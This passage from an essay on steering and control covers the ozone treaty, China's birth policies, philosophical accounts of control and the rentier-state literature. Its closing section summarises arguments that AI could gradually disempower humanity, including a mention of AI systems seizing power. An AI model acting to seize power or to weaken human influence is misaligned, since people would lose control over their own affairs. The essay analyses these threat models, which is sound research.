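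Garfinkel notes that losing that chance matters only if the people who took control would choose something better than what would happen anyway. A council of all the world's foragers, for example, might have banned farming forever. That would have spared many people hunger and disease, but it would also have prevented the cities, writing and medicine that farming later made possible.

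## The ozone treaty and China's birth limits: steering that worked and steering in doubt

People can influence a result without being able to get the result they want. Suppose a hotel shower has a faulty valve, so turning the tap makes the water hotter or colder at random. The guest turns the tap only when she dislikes the temperature, so the temperature depends on what she wants, but she can't choose whether the water gets hotter or colder. Pettit (2013) makes a similar distinction about government in the chapter *Democratic control*. On his account, citizens control their state only if their influence pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. *On the People's Terms*, the book that contains the chapter, contrasts this with merely "wayward" influence.

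Steering requires that an action move the outcome in a consistent direction, but an outcome can depend on people's preferences without this. Once a plumber repairs the valve, turning the tap left always makes the water warmer, so a guest who can feel the water can aim for a temperature and correct it when it changes.

People can set a direction and still not get what they want at a given moment. *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (Pettit 2019) gives an example in which you want to stop taking expensive weekend trips, so you give a friend your passport and tell him to return it only at a week's notice. On Friday you ask for it and he refuses. He is following the direction you set, even though you now want something else. Conversely, a ruling committee that always respected standards everybody accepts would, like the kind dictator, give citizens correspondence but not control. Pettit's remedies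 include elections, independent audits, courts and public protest, which let citizens notice when a government goes wrong and correct it.

It is less clear that all the citizens of a country share a direction, even in Pettit's fairly abstract sense. A treaty that lists chemicals and sets dates for ending their production avoids most of that difficulty.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would release chlorine high in the atmosphere, and that the chlorine would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Two years later, governments agreed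 in Montreal to limit CFCs.

The first version of the treaty required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the member governments decided to end production altogether, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Every government reports its production and trade to the United Nations each year, and scientists review the state of the ozone layer at least every four years. They also measure the gases directly, so the members don't have to rely on one another's reports.

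These measurements revealed a problem with CFC-11, which makers of insulating foam had used heavily. It still supplied a quarter of the chlorine reaching the stratosphere. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, analysed data from remote stations run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Between 2002 and 2012, the concentration of CFC-11 fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year. From 2015 to 2017 it fell only half as fast, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

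A gas can become scarcer while emissions rise, because the atmosphere also destroys some of it. If *M* is the mass of the gas in the air and *τ* is its average lifetime, then in the simplest model emissions are

*E* = d*M*/d*t* + *M*/*τ*.

Montzka and colleagues used a lifetime of 57.5 years for CFC-11. Suppose the air contains 5,750 gigagrams of it (a gigagram is 1,000 tonnes). About 100 gigagrams then break down each year. If the total falls by only 46 gigagrams in a year, emissions must have added 54, and if it falls by 33, they must have added 67. Using more detailed models and real measurements, Montzka and colleagues estimated emissions of 54 gigagrams a year for 2002–2012 and 67 for 2014–2016.

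Changes in air circulation could also have slowed the decline in CFC-11, but they could account for at most half of the apparent increase in emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, and in simulations it grew only when emissions did. After 2012, autumn air in Hawaii that was rich in CFC-11 also tended to contain other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Old foam and equipment were an unlikely source, because the share of their remaining CFC-11 that leaked each year would have had to double in 15 years. Most likely, somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

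Montzka said at the time that the damage should be minor if someone could find and control the source soon (Technology Networks, *Emissions of an ozone destroying chemical are rising again*). In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam companies in several Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces (*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*).

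Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and prosecuted some of those who broke the ban. Montzka and colleagues' follow-up study, *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (2021), found that emissions had dropped by about a quarter in one year.

| Period | Global CFC-11 emissions (gigagrams a year) |
|---|---|
| Peak in the late 1980s | About 350 |
| 2002–2012 | 54 |
| 2014–2016 | 67 |
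| 2019 | 52 |

Emissions from eastern China also returned to roughly their earlier level. Given the timing, exposure and enforcement probably ended most of the illegal production, though nobody can observe what the factories would have done without them. The correction was slow. Emissions had been rising for about five years before the first study appeared, and the stations could locate only part of the increase. But people noticed that emissions had departed from the target, looked for the source and acted, and most of the excess disappeared.

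### The ozone layer without a treaty

All this would have made little difference to the ozone layer if production had been going to fall anyway. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, simulated a world in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals kept growing by 3 per cent a year. At that rate, production increases about tenfold between 1987 and 2065. Compared with 1980, the simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. By then, summer levels of the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

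The simulation compares the treaty with no response at all, rather than a later or weaker one. Without the 1987 agreement, governments would probably still have acted long before 2065, because a large rise in skin cancer would have given them strong reasons to restrict CFCs. But the simulation does show that the level of production the treaty steered towards mattered to the atmosphere.

The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion: 2022*, published by the World Meteorological Organization, the UN Environment Programme and other agencies, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continue. Recovery is slow because the ozone-depleting chemicals stay in the atmosphere for a long time. Scientists could track these gases, which helped governments find out whether their measures were working without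 having to wait for the ozone layer to recover.

The Montreal Protocol is a counterexample to the claim that humanity has never steered anything global. The ozone layer covers the whole planet, every member state of the United Nations joined the treaty, and its members have aimed at a result, watched for deviations and corrected them. Humanity can be said to have done this even though the work was done by a few thousand diplomats, scientists and officials, because a collective agent can act through its officials, just as a town can repair a road without every resident taking part. The Protocol does not answer the more general objection that humanity has never been in control of its long-run future, because controlling a family of gases is a much smaller achievement.

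Several features made CFC emissions unusually easy to control. CFC-11 has no significant natural source, so any unexplained increase points to human activity. It also lasts long enough to reach monitoring stations thousands of kilometres away. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. DuPont, the largest of them, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The treaty restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and industrial countries paid into a fund that helped developing countries comply.

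A country that gave up CFCs didn't risk being conquered, unlike an early farming village that gave up its fields. Competition created some temptation to cheat, as the foam makers showed, but it didn't make compliance ruinous.

Many manufacturers switched to substitutes called hydrofluorocarbons, which don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce those as well. They were now using the same institutions to pursue a second target, which was needed partly because of how they had pursued the first.

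### China's birth limits

China's government also chose a target, monitored progress and acted on deviations, but demographers disagree about how much difference its efforts made. In the early 1970s it began a national campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children, under the slogan "later, longer, fewer". It introduced the one-child policy in 1979 and 1980 to keep the population below 1.2 billion in 2000.

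Local officials tried to keep births within quotas by checking women's contraception and punishing unauthorised births. They fined people, dismissed them from their jobs and, in many places, forced them to have abortions or be sterilised. Official statistics record more than 20 million sterilisations in 1983. Rural resistance was strong, and from 1984 the government allowed more exceptions, including a second child for many rural couples whose first was a girl. The 2000 census counted about 1.27 billion people, roughly 6 per cent more than the target.

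So there is no doubt that the government steered. The dispute concerns how different fertility would have been if it hadn't. Demographers usually measure fertility by the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at current birth rates for each age. In China it changed roughly as follows:

| Year or period | Total fertility rate | Policy |
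|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 5.8 | Before the main national campaign |
| 1979 | 2.7 to 2.8 | End of "later, longer, fewer" |
| 1980s | Mostly 2.2 to 2.9 | One child, with growing rural exceptions |
| 2000s | About 1.5 to 1.6 | One child, with exceptions |
| Early 2020s | About 1 | Three children allowed |

Officials have long claimed that the birth limits averted 400 million births. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, reject this figure. It includes births supposedly averted in the 1970s, before the one-child policy existed, and it depends on the assumption that earlier birth rates would have continued as China became richer, more urban and better educated. Fertility fell in many other countries that changed in these ways. Nearly three quarters of the fall in China's fertility between 1970 and the 2000s came before 1980. Whyte, Wang and Cai don't regard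 that earlier fall as voluntary, since officials were already putting heavy pressure on couples in the 1970s.

The number of births a limit averted depends on how many there would have been without it. Suppose a country has 20 million births a year for 30 years under a strict limit. If it would otherwise have had 32 million a year, the limit averted 360 million births. If fertility would have fallen considerably without the limit, leaving 24 million births a year, it averted only 120 million. The records of actual births would be identical in both cases, so they can't be used alone to tell which estimate is right.

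Daniel Goodkind agrees with comparing China to similar countries but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (2017), he estimated that the whole programme since the early 1970s had made China's population 360 to 520 million smaller by 2015. The lower figure comes from a comparison with Vietnam, which had its own two-child policy. The higher figure comes from a comparison with 16 countries that critics of the official claim had chosen. That second comparison also implies that the one-child policy alone accounted for about 400 million of the reduction.

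Goodkind's figures count both the births that the limits directly prevented and the descendants those people would have had. If a policy prevents a million births in 1980, it also removes about half a million future mothers. If each of them would have had two children, another million people are missing a generation later, whatever the policy is by then. Counting descendants is reasonable, but it makes the total larger than the number of births that couples gave up.

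He also has a good answer to the argument that most of the fall came early. The later drop, from 2.75 children per woman to 1.5, was smaller than the earlier drop from 5.8, but it makes the difference between growth and decline. If women need about 2.1 children each to replace themselves, 100 women would have about 171 granddaughters at 2.75 children each and 51 at 1.5. Even a modest reduction in family size from the one-child policy could therefore have a large effect on the population.

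Goodkind has to establish that fertility would have stayed well above 1.5 without the policy. He argues that China's fertility became very low two or three decades earlier than its income would suggest. Zhao and Zhang (2018) replied that social and economic change had been the main force behind China's fertility since the mid-1990s. Wang Feng, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*, also objected that Goodkind gave too little attention in his projections to how people's circumstances and wishes had changed.

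A year later, Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, tried to make the comparison depend less on which countries researchers chose. They used a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other countries chosen to resemble China as closely as possible before a policy began. Any later gap between China and the combination is an estimate of the policy's effect. They found that the 1970s campaign had done much to reduce fertility, but that the one-child policy had added little.

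This method also has limits, because no combination of countries closely resembles China in every important respect, and some of the countries had family planning programmes of their own. Still, the evidence for a substantial effect of the whole programme is stronger than the evidence for a large additional effect of the one-child rule. Goodkind and the synthetic control study both support a substantial overall effect, though they differ on how much the one-child rule added. If that is right, the steering worked best before the one-child rule began.

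### When the government wanted more births

China's leaders then reversed direction, allowing all couples to have two children from 2016 and three from 2021. In 2025 they introduced an annual payment of 3,600 yuan, about $500, for each child under three. But births fell from around 18 million in 2016 to 9.5 million in 2024 and 7.9 million in 2025, according to China's National Bureau of Statistics. The government is still steering, but births are moving away from its target.

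We can't conclude from the recent figures that couples had wanted small families all along and that the limits never mattered. A one-child limit could have prevented births in 1985, when many rural families wanted several children, but hardly any in 2015, when most families wanted one or two. The number of potential mothers is also falling, partly because so few girls were born earlier, and this reduces births. But births have fallen much too steeply since 2016 for this to be the only cause, and China's total fertility rate, which doesn't depend on the number of potential mothers, has fallen too.

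The reversal does show that the government's influence was lopsided. Officials could threaten a woman who was pregnant without permission, but permission to have three children has no effect on a couple who want one. A payment of 3,600 yuan a year doesn't buy much childcare in Shanghai. In the bridge example, the government would have a toll to keep cars off but no equally strong way to attract them. It could steer births upwards as effectively only if it paid far more or used a kind of coercion it has so far avoided.

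### The driver and the instructor

If the critics of the one-child policy are right, China's government spent decades steering towards an outcome that the country would largely have reached without the policy. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a case in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that suggests someone can steer without changing where they end up.

Sally is learning to drive in a car with dual controls. She wants to turn right at a junction, looks at the road and turns the wheel, and the car goes right. Her instructor does nothing, but he also wanted the car to go right. If Sally had shown any sign of going another way, he would have used his own controls to turn right.

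Sally steered the car round the corner, in that she aimed to turn right, watched the road and adjusted the wheel as she went. But the car would have turned right whatever she wanted. Fischer and Ravizza say she has guidance control, which concerns how she actually brings about the turn, but lacks regulative control, which requires the power to make the car go elsewhere. They use such cases to argue that a person can be morally responsible for what she does even if she could not have brought about anything else.

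If the instructor cares only about the route, Sally still decides whether to brake gently and how wide to take the corner. The outcome is independent of what she wants only if it is defined as turning right. Similarly, the Chinese government may have made little difference to average family size in 2010 but a great deal of difference to who had a second child, how old they were and what officials did to them.

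The comparison fails in one respect, because only the instructor is a backup that exercises control. He has his own destination and will act if Sally doesn't. Urbanisation and schooling have no target for the number of children. They would have reduced fertility, perhaps faster or more slowly than the government wanted.

### The cowboy who does nothing

Pettit's cowboy is the reverse of Sally. He lets his cattle wander as long as they stay roughly where he wants them, and rides after them only if they stray. On a quiet day they follow the grass down the valley without his intervening. He still has standby control over where they go, because if he had wanted them in the next valley, they would have been there.

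The cowboy has this control without causally contributing to the cattle's path, at least on the quiet day. The grass, the slope and the animals' hunger were enough to bring them down the valley. Although they would have gone elsewhere if he had chased them, his holding back doesn't count as a contribution. If it did, every passing hiker who could have frightened the cattle and didn't would have contributed too. The cowboy differs from the hiker because he is watching with an aim and is ready to act on it.

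Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, distinguishes between explaining why a pattern arose or has continued and explaining why it is resilient, meaning that it would survive disturbances. The cattle are in the valley today because of the grass, but their presence there is resilient because the cowboy would bring them back if a thunderstorm scattered them.

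Resilience doesn't always involve a controller. *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control* (Hindriks 2021) recounts another of Pettit's illustrations, a ball that rolls in a straight line between posts it never touches. The posts would keep the ball on course if it veered, but they have no target and detect nothing. A heating system that comes on only when a room gets too cold is closer to the cowboy because it responds to the temperature it measures, though a person has to choose the setting.

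Hindriks doubts that the causes in Pettit's real examples are only standing by. Pettit suggested that slave owners usually kept slaves out of habit or conviction, and that economic self-interest took over only when somebody challenged the practice. Hindriks replies that slaves were a source of cheap labour and owners bought them on a market, so self-interest seems to have been at work all along. The same could be true of the cowboy. If the cattle keep to the valley because he whipped them back last week, he contributed to today's path even though he is doing nothing now.

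The ozone treaty raises the same difficulty. Most foam makers today probably use other chemicals because their equipment and suppliers are set up for them, so the treaty's members are standing by in those cases. But some makers would presumably go back to CFC-11 if it were legal, so the ban still affects what they do every day. It is easier to establish how the members would respond to a deviation, because they have already dealt with one. There is less evidence about how a controller would respond if they have never needed to intervene, such as a cowboy with very placid cattle or a person with an unused veto over an AI system.

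## Oil-funded states: what happens when a government needs its people less

Taxpayers can have a veto over their ruler even if they never use it. A king who needs their money for a war has to consider what they might do if he ignores their demands, even if they have always paid. If he then finds oil and can pay for the war without them, they lose the veto, even though what they want and how they behave haven't changed.

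Oil-funded states are the closest historical test of whether people who contribute less to a government also lose influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore compare them with states that could fund themselves from the output of AI.

### How taxes give people influence

The sociologist Charles Tilly traced part of the growth of representative government in Europe to war. Armies needed money, food and recruits, and rulers had to get these from people who could hide their grain, evade taxes or rebel. Many rulers found it easier to bargain, and their concessions included parliaments with a say over taxation. In a 1985 essay, "War Making and State Making as Organized Crime", Tilly contrasted these rulers with those of newer states, who had less need to bargain at home because their armies often got weapons and training from abroad in return for commodities or an alliance.

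Scholars of the Middle East developed a similar argument about money. In economics, a rent is income beyond what it costs to produce something, so oil that costs $10 a barrel to extract and sells for $70 brings a large rent. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, credits Hussein Mahdavy with defining "rentier state" in its modern sense, as a state that receives substantial rents from abroad. Hazem Beblawi later added that the rents must go directly to the state and that only a few people may be involved in producing them. By that definition, a country with a million coffee growers isn't a rentier state, because its export income goes to the growers first. Giacomo Luciani, who edited a 1987 book on the subject with Beblawi, argued that a government with enough oil revenue can tax people lightly or not at all, and that people who pay little tax are less likely to demand a say in how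 the government spends its money.

An invented kingdom shows how the bargain could break down. The king spends 100 a year. His subjects want a parliament that would audit him, which he expects to cost him 15 a year in luxuries. If he refuses, they will withhold a fifth of their taxes. He gives way if *sT* > *c*, where *T* is tax revenue, *s* is the share they withhold and *c* is the cost of the parliament to him.

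| Revenue from taxes | Revenue from oil | Loss if subjects withhold a fifth of their taxes | Does the king grant a parliament? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 20 | Yes |
| 80 | 20 | 16 | Yes |
| 60 | 40 | 12 | No |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | No |

The first 20 of oil revenue makes no visible difference, but after the next 20, the subjects lose their parliament. They could still get it if they wanted it enough to withhold two fifths of their taxes, because a king who raises 60 from them would lose 24 and give way. Once he collects no taxes from them, a tax strike costs him nothing, however many people support it.

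Oil can also reduce *s*. Ross describes governments that spend oil money on jobs and favours, so fewer people want to protest. They also spend it on preventing independent unions, business groups and other associations from forming, which makes it harder for people to organise. A third use is repression, because even if people in an oil state want democracy as much as anyone else, their government can afford more police and soldiers to stop them.

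The political scientist Jill Crystal found something close to this bargain in Kuwait and Qatar. Before oil, the rulers got much of their revenue from merchants and had to listen to them. Oil made the rulers less accountable to the merchants, who largely withdrew from politics and grew rich on state contracts and protected markets. The merchants lost real influence, but most Kuwaitis and Qataris weren't merchants and had much less influence to begin with.

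John Waterbury, another political scientist, doubts that the European story applies to the Middle East. He argues that heavy taxation there has provoked revolts, but he sees little evidence that it has led people to demand that rulers account for how they spent the money. If he is right, most of the region never had a bargain between taxpayers and rulers for oil to end.

### Comparing countries with one another

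Ross tested the claim on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He gave each a democracy score from 0 to 10 and asked whether countries that relied more on fuel exports had lower scores five years later. He controlled for each country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and its membership in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

A country whose fuel exports were worth about 45 per cent of its economy, like Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in the mid-1990s, scored about 1.5 points lower for democracy than it otherwise would have. Exports of other minerals were similarly associated with less democracy, but exports of food and other farm products were not. This difference fits Beblawi's definition, because farming employs many people and usually pays them directly. The association with oil weakened when Ross allowed for the general lack of democracy in the Middle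 East and sub-Saharan Africa, but it didn't disappear.

The same discovery should matter less in a richer country. For a country of 20 million people that begins to export $10 billion of oil a year, Ross's model predicts a fall of 0.93 points if average income was $800 beforehand, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

Ross also tried to estimate how much of the association was due to taxes. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and business taxes were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. Allowing for government spending reduced it by 7 per cent, and allowing for military spending reduced it by 6 per cent. He calls this a crude test, but taken at face value, it suggests that the loss of the tax bargain is a fairly small part of oil's effect. The effect of taxes also faded within two or three years, which is surprising if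 taxation works by building lasting institutions.

A larger problem is that oil states may differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil. For instance, a monarchy's weakness might explain both why it gave foreign companies generous drilling rights and why it remained undemocratic. Researchers can control for lasting differences like this with country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself at other times. Ross mentions in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

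### Comparing countries with themselves

In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published a study that focused on comparisons within countries, using data from as early as 1800. They first looked at 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. More resource income seemed to go with less democracy in eight of them and with more democracy in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In their main statistical model, which covered 163 countries, higher oil income went with more democracy, if anything. They concluded there was no "resource curse".

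Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that the 53 countries lacked a comparison group. Suppose an oil state's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 on a 100-point scale, while similar countries without oil rise from 20 to 50. Someone who looked only at the oil state might think that oil had helped, although oil could have lowered its score by 20 points. This is a good criticism of the country-by-country results, but it doesn't apply to Haber and Menaldo's main model, which includes countries without oil and allows for changes that affected every country in the same year.

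Andersen and Ross had a different objection, that the main model assumes oil had the same effect for two centuries. Before 1918 no country produced even $100 of oil per person a year at 2007 prices. Four did in 1949, and 49 in 2006. Until the late 1960s, a few large Western companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the companies' operations or forced new contracts on them. One study that Andersen and Ross cite estimates that expropriation raised governments' share of oil profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. If oil affects politics by giving governments money they needn't ask their people for, most of the effect should appear after that change.

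Andersen and Ross therefore reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, allowing the effect to differ before and after about 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries with it. When they counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, the difference was fivefold.

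They also found a negative effect after 1980 when they compared each country with itself over time, but its size depends heavily on the date of the break. In the version they find more plausible, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers the democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the break is in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is in 1984. They estimate that oil explains about 3 per cent of the variation over time in producing countries' scores after 1984.

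The timing is the best evidence that control of the revenue matters, because the oil was often there before governments received most of the profits. But Andersen and Ross acknowledge they can't prove nationalisation was responsible. They lacked reliable enough data to test whether the effect began in each country when its own government took control. Other things also changed after 1980. For example, Soviet power collapsed in Eastern Europe, and several countries with little oil became democracies within a few years. Haber and Menaldo's model allows for democracy spreading within a region, but may not remove all of this influence.

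Latin America is an exception to the general pattern. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning showed that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Dunning's explanation also depends on oil replacing taxes. In a very unequal country, the rich may resist democracy because they expect the poor majority to tax them heavily. If the government can spend oil money on the poor instead, the rich have less reason to resist.

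*The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross's review of later research, concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments more durable. This claim is narrower and better supported than the claim that oil makes countries less democratic. In Andersen and Ross's data, both oil producers and other countries became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but the oil producers gained less. Most of their citizens seem to have missed an increase in influence that people elsewhere obtained, rather than losing influence they already had, as the Gulf merchants did.

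### Tax money and windfalls under the same laws

Countries differ in so many ways that it helps to compare local governments within one country. Brazil has more than 5,000, with the same powers and elections every four years. Gadenne (2016), in *Tax Me, But Spend Wisely?*, studied how they used two kinds of extra money. Some collected more tax after joining a programme that helped them modernise their tax offices. They chose when to apply, but the programme's supplier determined when they could start, so Gadenne could use differences in the starting date to estimate the programme's effect. Others received larger federal transfers because their population had crossed one of 14 thresholds. Mayors and councils were equally free to decide how to spend either kind.

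Five years after a municipality invested one real in its tax office through the programme, it was collecting about one real more in taxes every year. Municipalities used the extra taxes to increase school infrastructure by 4 to 5 per cent and to improve its quality by a tenth of a standard deviation, on an index covering features such as computers, libraries and sewage connections. Transfers of the same size had no effect on either. Gadenne also cites evidence that the transfers increased corruption, while her own results suggest the tax money did not.

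The two kinds of money mostly went to different municipalities, which might have had different priorities. But Gadenne found the same result in the few municipalities that had both, and the effect of transfers did not vary with the municipal characteristics she could observe. Neither kind of money significantly improved health facilities, however, and an earlier study found that the same transfers had improved education in the 1980s. So there is good evidence that these governments treated tax money differently, but not that transfers are always wasted.

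It is also unclear why they treated it differently. The invented king gives way because his subjects can withhold money, but Brazilian taxpayers may have noticed a higher tax bill and asked what the mayor was doing with the money. In support of this, Gadenne found some evidence that the difference between taxes and transfers was smaller in places with a local radio station, which could tell residents about public money they hadn't paid themselves. If information is the main reason, people who contribute less could keep much of their influence, as long as someone publishes the accounts and they can still vote the mayor out. Subjects without a vote would need some other way to punish a king who wasted oil money.

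*Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez, 2016) made a similar comparison in Colombia, with actual oil money. Local property taxes there depend on an official register of land and buildings. When the authorities update the register, recorded values rise and so does tax revenue, even if the mayor has done nothing. Martínez compared these increases with increases in oil royalties and found that the additional tax revenue improved local public services. He suggests that voters may not know or care what happens to money they didn't pay themselves.

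How much a local government taxes depends on more than its royalties. In 2012 Colombia reduced royalties to oil- and mineral-producing municipalities. *Avoiding a natural resource curse*, which followed 1,078 municipalities from 2006 to 2017, found that the producing ones with more efficient administrations made more effort to raise their own revenue.

The Brazilian and Colombian comparisons both measure whether people got better services, which is closer to correspondence than to dependence on preferences. Testing for dependence would require comparing towns where residents wanted different things, to see whether spending from taxes varied with those differences more closely than spending from royalties did.

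### Norway and Botswana

By Ross's measure, Norway's fuel exports were worth 13.5 per cent of its economy in 1995, and Iran's were worth 12 per cent in 1983. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, treats Norway and Botswana as successes that any account of the resource curse must explain.

The usual explanation for Norway is that strong institutions came before the oil. Norway has had a parliament since 1814, governments have needed that parliament's support since 1884, and women gained the vote on the same terms as men in 1913. The first large oil discovery came in 1969, and by the time the money arrived, voters could already remove politicians who misused it. In 1990 parliament created a fund to save oil revenue, and since 2001 a guideline has limited annual spending from it based on the fund's expected return.

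Norwegians also still pay high taxes, which cover most of what their government spends. Norway suggests that citizens who have influence when a windfall arrives can use that influence to keep the government dependent on them. It doesn't show that a democracy can survive when the state no longer needs its citizens' money. A stricter test would be a long-standing democracy that abolished income tax and paid for all its spending from its fund, but no sizeable country has tried this.

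Botswana was much poorer when its windfall came. It became independent as a democracy in 1966, a year before prospectors found its first major diamond deposit. In Ross's data for 1995, its exports of minerals other than fuel were worth 35 per cent of its economy, the highest share of any country. It has held regular elections since independence, but the same party won all of them until 2024, so for decades nobody could be sure that voters would be able to remove it. Voters removed it that year, after a slump in diamond sales.

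### What an oil-funded ruler still needs

Iran in the 1970s came closer to the invented kingdom. Ross cites the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who called the Shah's government a "rentier absolutist state". The Shah spent much of the country's oil revenue on the armed forces. He needed few taxes from ordinary Iranians, but he needed oil workers and soldiers. In late 1978 the oil workers went on strike and production collapsed. In February 1979, after many soldiers had deserted, the army's leaders declared themselves neutral and the monarchy fell.

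In Beblawi's definition, only a few people produce a rentier state's income. Iran shows that this can give those few more influence, because the Shah could survive without taxes from a million shopkeepers more easily than without tens of thousands of oil workers. The shopkeepers also contributed to his fall, by closing the bazaars and joining the protests. Oil had reduced the state's need for most people's taxes, but the state still depended on human labour and was still vulnerable to crowds.

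A ruler who pays people to stay quiet still depends on them to some extent. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending, including 500,000 homes and 60,000 security jobs. This looks like steering by the king, who wanted to keep power, saw governments falling in neighbouring countries, and acted before the same could happen at home. But he would have had less reason to build the homes if his subjects' discontent hadn't mattered. What they wanted affected how much they received, although it didn't give them a say over who ruled.

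If taxation gives people influence, a government that runs short of oil money should have to give some of that influence back. Jordan relied partly on foreign aid and money that its citizens sent home from abroad, and both fell in the 1980s. Laurie Brand, whose study Ross cites, argues that the fall increased pressure for political representation. In 1989, the country held its first parliamentary election in over 20 years. Saudi Arabia introduced a value-added tax of 5 per cent in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, but its people still can't elect a national parliament. By the time a ruler needs taxes again, he may have spent decades buying loyalty and building up the police, so *s* in the kingdom's formula could stay low even as *T* rises.

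The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the claim that people who contribute less also lose influence. When a government stops needing people's taxes, they lose one way of putting pressure on it, and this probably helps dictators stay in power. A government that also stopped needing soldiers, police and officials could become much less responsive. Their refusal to cooperate has brought down oil-funded rulers, and no oil state has yet been able to replace them all.

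Oil states are less useful for learning what happens when nobody is in charge. No one could have changed the overall result of the spread of farming by changing their mind, but in an oil-funded monarchy someone receives the money and decides how to divide it between palaces, schools and the army. If the king came to want a parliament, his country could have one next year, so its policies still depend on what somebody wants.

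## Gradual disempowerment by AI: which kind of influence the argument needs

An oil-funded king can do without taxes, but not without soldiers, police and officials. Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if AI could do their jobs as well, along with almost everybody else's. Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states respond to what people do, and at present they give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
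2. Two things keep them that way. People take deliberate action, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both of these safeguards weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
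5. Trouble in one system can spread to the others. A company can use its wealth to change the law, for example, and then use the law to become wealthier.
6. If all the systems get worse together, people could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

None of this requires an AI system to seize power or disobey its owner. The argument depends mostly on the third claim, which is also where the meaning of "influence" matters most.

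### Where the wording shifts

Kulveit and colleagues mention many ways in which people affect large systems. They belong to different kinds of influence:

| What people do | How Kulveit and colleagues describe it | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Work in firms, offices and armies | An implicit source of alignment | Causal contribution |
| Buy things for themselves | Control in one place, implicit preferences in another | Dependence on preferences |
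| Vote | Control | Mainly dependence on preferences |
| Boycott, strike or buy according to their values | Steering the economy | Attempted steering |
| Moderate content or set school curricula | Guiding culture | Attempted steering |

Kulveit and colleagues describe shopping in two ways. In their six claims, they list consumer choice among the explicit actions that keep the economy aligned. In their chapter on the economy, they contrast deliberate acts such as boycotts with the preferences that people reveal in everyday purchases, which they consider more important. The second description is better because someone who buys a coffee usually just wants a coffee, and the supply can depend on such purchases without anybody steering it, as the market of random traders showed.

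A strike is harder to classify because it combines two kinds of influence. Strikers try to steer their employer by withholding their contribution, which works only if the employer needs their labour. If AI can do the work instead, the workers can still have a goal, watch what the employer does and walk out when they dislike it, but walking out no longer has much effect.

So the argument begins with a loss of contribution and ends with a loss of correspondence, since "alignment" here means that people get what they want. In between, Kulveit and colleagues warn that human preferences will shape the economy less, that people will be less able to steer culture, and that citizens will be unable to influence their governments. They treat these as roughly the same loss, but a person could suffer one without the others.

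### Three ways to lose power

Bales divides the possible losses differently. In what he calls domination, AI systems have illegitimate power to make people do things they otherwise wouldn't. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, perhaps because they can't get food or shelter. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses whatever influence it would otherwise have had over the decisions that shape civilisation.

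Bales writes about AI systems that seize power, which isn't what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. But he mentions in his notes that many systems with modest goals could together incapacitate or disenfranchise people without any of them aiming to. That possibility, which he leaves for others to examine, is close to gradual disempowerment.

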